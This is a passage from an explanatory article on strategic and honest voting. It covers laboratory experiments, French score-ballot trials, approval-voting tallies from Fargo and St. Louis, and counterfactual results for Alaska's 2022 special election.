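Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, tested how 734 people in France and Canada voted under different methods. Most groups had 21 members, each with a different position from 0 to 20 on a line. Candidates A, B, C, D and E stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. In elections that counted for payment, each participant earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's. C, in the centre, was the Condorcet winner.

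Every group held four plurality elections and four two-round elections, in which the top two candidates went to a runoff unless one won a majority in the first round. Six groups then held four approval elections, and four other groups held four IRV elections. Participants saw the results after each election.

| Method | Elections won by C | Rule that described the votes well | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
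| Plurality | 45 of 92 | Best reply to the other ballots | 87% by the fourth election |
| Two-round | About half of 92 | Vote for the one you prefer among the top three | 71% |
| Approval | 19 of 24 | Leader rule | 87% |
| IRV | 0 of 16 | Rank honestly | 91% |

The accuracy figures are per vote for plurality and the first round of two-round elections, per yes-or-no choice for approval ballots, and per pair of candidates for IRV ballots. Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the strategy is easy to work out, and otherwise use a rule of thumb or vote honestly.

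Under plurality, the share of participants who voted for the candidate closest to them fell from 69% in the first election to 45% in the fourth, as they learned. IRV voters kept ranking the candidates honestly, and C lost every time to B or D in a centre squeeze, because B and D picked up votes from the eliminated extremists and C picked up none.

The 87% for approval voting is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks. Suppose C leads and B is second. A voter who ignores the polls and approves every candidate worth more than the average would still agree with the leader rule in about 86% of the clear-cut cases. The two rules differ more in the number of approvals per ballot. The above-average rule would produce about 2.6 and the leader rule about 2.0. Participants gave about 1.8, which is closer to the leader rule.

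Insincere approval ballots were rare. Participants approved the candidate they liked less but not the one they liked more in only 78 of 5,040 pairs of candidates. C won all 12 of the third and fourth approval elections, which fits Kloeckner's proof that the leader rule leads to the Condorcet winner when everyone is positioned on a single line.

### Rules of thumb

Approval voters looked much less skilful in an online experiment by Scheuerman and colleagues. The 104 participants saw how many votes each of five candidates had so far, how many ballots were still missing, and how much money they would earn if each candidate won. In single-winner elections, only 25.6% of their ballots were the best available. About a third approved every candidate worth more than zero, and about half approved only the one, two or three most valuable candidates.

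Low stakes help explain why participants often missed the best ballot. In one election and its variants, only 18.4% of ballots were the best available. In that election, a candidate worth 1 cent had four votes, candidates worth 25, 10, 5 and 0 cents had three each, and no other ballots were missing. Approving only the 25-cent candidate created a two-way tie with an average value of 13 cents. Also approving the 10-cent candidate created a three-way tie worth 12 cents on average, a loss of only one cent.

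Participants did little better when one of the leading candidates would have cost them a dollar. With three ballots missing, the best strategy was to approve every other candidate, including one worth nothing. Only 17.3% did so, up from 5.8% when no ballots were missing. Many people seem reluctant to approve a candidate they don't positively like, even to keep out a worse one, so Niemi's distinction between voting for a candidate and approving of one apparently matters to real voters.

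The two experiments differ in ways that could account for the gap. Van der Straeten and colleagues let people repeat the same election with candidates on a familiar left–right line, while Scheuerman and colleagues presented a series of unrelated puzzles. Public elections fall in between, since voters know the parties well but rarely face the same candidates four times in a row.

### Score ballots at French polling stations

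In theory, a strategic voter in a large electorate needs only the top and bottom scores. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports how French voters used score ballots. During the first round of the 2017 presidential election, 1,677 people at four polling stations cast their official vote and then filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the researchers. At the stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, participants were randomly assigned a scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

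| Share of participants in Hérouville | Scale 0–3 | Scale 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only top and bottom scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Gave only top and bottom scores to the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used the whole range, from lowest to highest | 83.5% | 65% |

The share of approval-style ballots was higher, about 26%, in the American exit poll mentioned in the second section. Even these low figures may overstate strategic voting, because a voter who loves one candidate and loathes the rest can honestly give only the highest and lowest scores.

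About a third of voters with the longer scale did not use all of it, nearly always because they gave nobody a 5. A voter whose highest score is 4 has at most four fifths of the possible influence on a contest between two candidates. Baujard and colleagues therefore object that longer scales give voters unequal weight. Voters lose influence when they treat the ballot like a school report and think no candidate deserves full marks.

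Participants' middle scores reflected their feelings about the candidates more than the candidates' chances of winning. Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon were both serious contenders, so a strategic voter had reason to give each of them an extreme score. Among participants who did not approve Le Pen, only 7% gave her a middle score on either scale. Among those who did not approve Mélenchon, 33% gave him a middle score on the shorter scale and 44% did on the longer one.

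These ballots had no effect on who was elected, so participants had no practical reason to exaggerate. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method and parties and the media explained how it worked. The participants were also volunteers, a little over half of those who voted at these stations. But the lack of real stakes may not be the whole explanation, because Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, also found scores in the laboratory that contradict strict rationality.

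An earlier trial shows that voters respond even to changes that should make no strategic difference. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,340 people who filled in both an approval ballot and a score ballot during the 2012 presidential election. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, 53% of voters approved someone they scored 1 but no one they scored 0. With scores of −1, 0 and 1, 73% approved only candidates they gave the top score. Le Pen came fifth of ten candidates on the first scale and eighth on the second.

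Part of that difference arose because blanks counted as 0 on both scales, which was the middle score on one of them. The 2017 trial removed this problem by counting blanks as the lowest score. Most minor candidates still did better when the scale started at −1, because many voters would not give a negative score to someone they hardly knew.

### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, provide the main evidence from binding public elections. *Ranked Choice Voting And the Center Squeeze* (Clelland, 2023), another version of the Alaska study discussed in the first section, lists the average number of approvals in the two cities' early elections. For the two French trials, the averages in the table are the sums of the candidates' approval rates.

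| Election | Candidates | Approvals per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission 2020, two seats | 7 | 2.3 |
| Fargo commission 2022, two seats | 15 | 3.1 |
| Fargo mayor 2022 | 7 | 1.6 |
| St. Louis mayoral primary 2021 | 4 | 1.6 |
| St. Louis ward primaries 2021 (six wards) | 3 | 1.1 or 1.2 |
| St. Louis ward primary 2021 (one ward) | 6 | 1.4 |
| French presidential trial 2012 | 10 | 2.6 |
| French presidential trial 2017, Hérouville | 11 | 2.5 |

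In the three-candidate wards, at least 80% to 90% of voters must have cast bullet votes, assuming everyone approved someone. The averages for races with more candidates are less informative, because an average of 1.6 could mean that 40% cast bullet votes and everyone else approved two candidates, or that 70% cast bullet votes and everyone else approved three.

St. Louis uses approval voting only in primaries, from which two candidates advance to a general election. Voters there approved fewer than two candidates on average. Voters in these primaries have to consider who would win the general election as well as who will reach it, so their ballots are an imperfect guide to how people vote in single-round elections.

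St. Louis voters again approved few candidates in the March 2025 mayoral primary, where the four candidates' shares added up to about 140%, or 1.4 approvals per ballot. Missouri had banned ranked-choice voting by constitutional amendment in November 2024, but an exception allowed the city to keep its primary. North Dakota banned approval voting statewide in 2025, which ended its use in Fargo. In California, supporters of approval voting in non-presidential primaries received permission in November 2026 to start collecting the 546,651 signatures they need (Winger, 2026, *California Initiative for Approval Voting*).

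### Alaska with approval and STAR ballots

Based on the low averages in Fargo and St. Louis, Clelland thinks Peltola would probably have beaten Begich, the Condorcet winner, in Alaska's August 2022 special election under approval voting too.

About 30% of the voters ranked only one candidate, and Clelland assumes they would have cast bullet votes. The rest could have approved their second choice as well. If the same share of every group does so, Clelland's counts give these results:

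| Bullet votes, as a share of all ballots | Begich | Peltola | Palin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65,700 | 78,600 | 63,600 | Peltola |
| 80% | 77,300 | 81,300 | 68,100 | Peltola |
| 70% | 88,900 | 84,100 | 72,700 | Begich |
| 40% | 123,700 | 92,300 | 86,300 | Begich |

The winner changes when bullet votes make up about 75% of the total. If Alaskans had voted like people in St. Louis's three-candidate wards, Peltola would have won. If they had averaged 1.6 approvals, as voters did in that city's 2021 mayoral primary, Begich would have won easily, although that primary had a fourth candidate to approve. Clelland's forecast therefore depends on whether a statewide partisan race resembles a ward primary, and there is little evidence on that.

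The result also depends on who casts the bullet votes. Suppose everyone follows the leader rule and expects Begich to finish first and Peltola second. Begich's supporters then approve only Begich, and nearly all of Peltola's approve only Peltola. Palin's supporters who rank Begich second approve both Palin and Begich, to stop Peltola. Begich wins by about 88,300 to 79,600, as expected, even though 77% of the ballots are bullet votes. If the same number of bullet votes were spread evenly across the groups, Peltola would win by about 82,100 to 80,300. Voters who at first expected a race between Peltola and Palin would also settle on Begich after a few polls.

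Clelland's prediction that Begich would have won under STAR has a stronger basis. Clelland assumes that everyone who ranked all three candidates would give their second choice at least one star. If all second choices get the same number of stars, Begich always reaches the runoff and beats Peltola there.

Bullet votes could change this result too. In a runoff against Peltola, Begich needs the support of Palin's voters, whose ballots count for him only if they give him at least one star. Peltola would have won if more than about 29% of the Palin supporters who ranked all three candidates had given their second choice no stars. But these voters had already chosen to rank a second choice, and under STAR they have a good reason to give that candidate stars, so a Begich victory still seems much more likely.

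The same three candidates and a fourth ran again that November. After the August result, Republicans had reason to think Begich was more likely than Palin to beat Peltola. Some observers wondered whether Palin's supporters would switch to him, but Clelland reports that this "emphatically did not happen". IRV again eliminated Begich before Palin. Switching would probably have failed anyway, because Peltola had become the Condorcet winner and led Begich head-to-head by 55.4% to 44.6%. The voters' reluctance to abandon Palin resembles the honest IRV rankings in the laboratory.

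### What a bullet vote means

A bullet vote alone doesn't show whether an approval voter is being strategic or is ignoring strategy and treating the ballot as a plurality ballot, though it is often taken as a sign of one or the other. The table compares two voters who rank the candidates A, B, C but differ in how much they like B. Their honest ballots follow the midpoint rule.

| Utilities for A, B and C | Honest ballot | Strategic ballot if A and B lead | Strategic ballot if B and C lead |
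|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | A and B | A | A and B |
| 10, 2, 0 | A | A | A and B |

If A and B are the front-runners, a bullet vote for A is strategic for the first voter, while the second voter would cast that ballot whether voting honestly or strategically. If B and C are the front-runners, a bullet vote for A is poor strategy for both voters, but it is still the second voter's honest ballot. Researchers can't distinguish these two voters using a city's published totals, or even a full set of anonymous ballots.

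Bullet votes also have causes unrelated to this choice. A voter may know only one candidate, be indifferent among the others, or be used to voting for one person. Scheuerman and colleagues cite researchers who studied professional societies with approval ballots and concluded that many members voted as if in a plurality election, marking only their favourite. Approving several candidates doesn't prove honesty either, since strategic voters do the same when their favourite is weak.

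Separate ratings of the candidates would help explain bullet votes. If someone privately rates two candidates 5 and 4 out of 5 but approves only the first, the bullet vote isn't the result of disliking everyone else. IVN's *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* (2017) describes a Center for Election Science poll on the 2016 US presidential election that collected such ratings. Respondents rated nine possible candidates from 0 to 5 by how much they wanted each to be president, regardless of their chances, and also voted under several methods. Nobody went against their favourite under approval or score voting. Some did under plurality, and even more did under IRV, which the Center thinks may reflect confusion about how to vote strategically. The approval result agrees with the theory that approving a favourite is always safe, but it doesn't explain why people did or didn't approve a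 second candidate.

The French trials come closer to answering that, because the same person filled in both an approval ballot and a score ballot. Researchers can see whether a bullet voter gave other candidates high scores. But the scores may also be strategic, and researchers can't tell from them whom the voter expected to win. To identify strategy, they would need each voter's approvals, honest ratings and beliefs about the candidates' chances.

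A still better test would change the front-runners while keeping voters' preferences the same. Honest voters would cast the same ballots, while strategic voters would add or drop their second choice. A survey experiment could do this by showing different polls to randomly chosen groups of respondents. In real elections, researchers could borrow Kawai and Watanabe's approach and compare neighbourhoods with similar voters in districts where different candidates are ahead.
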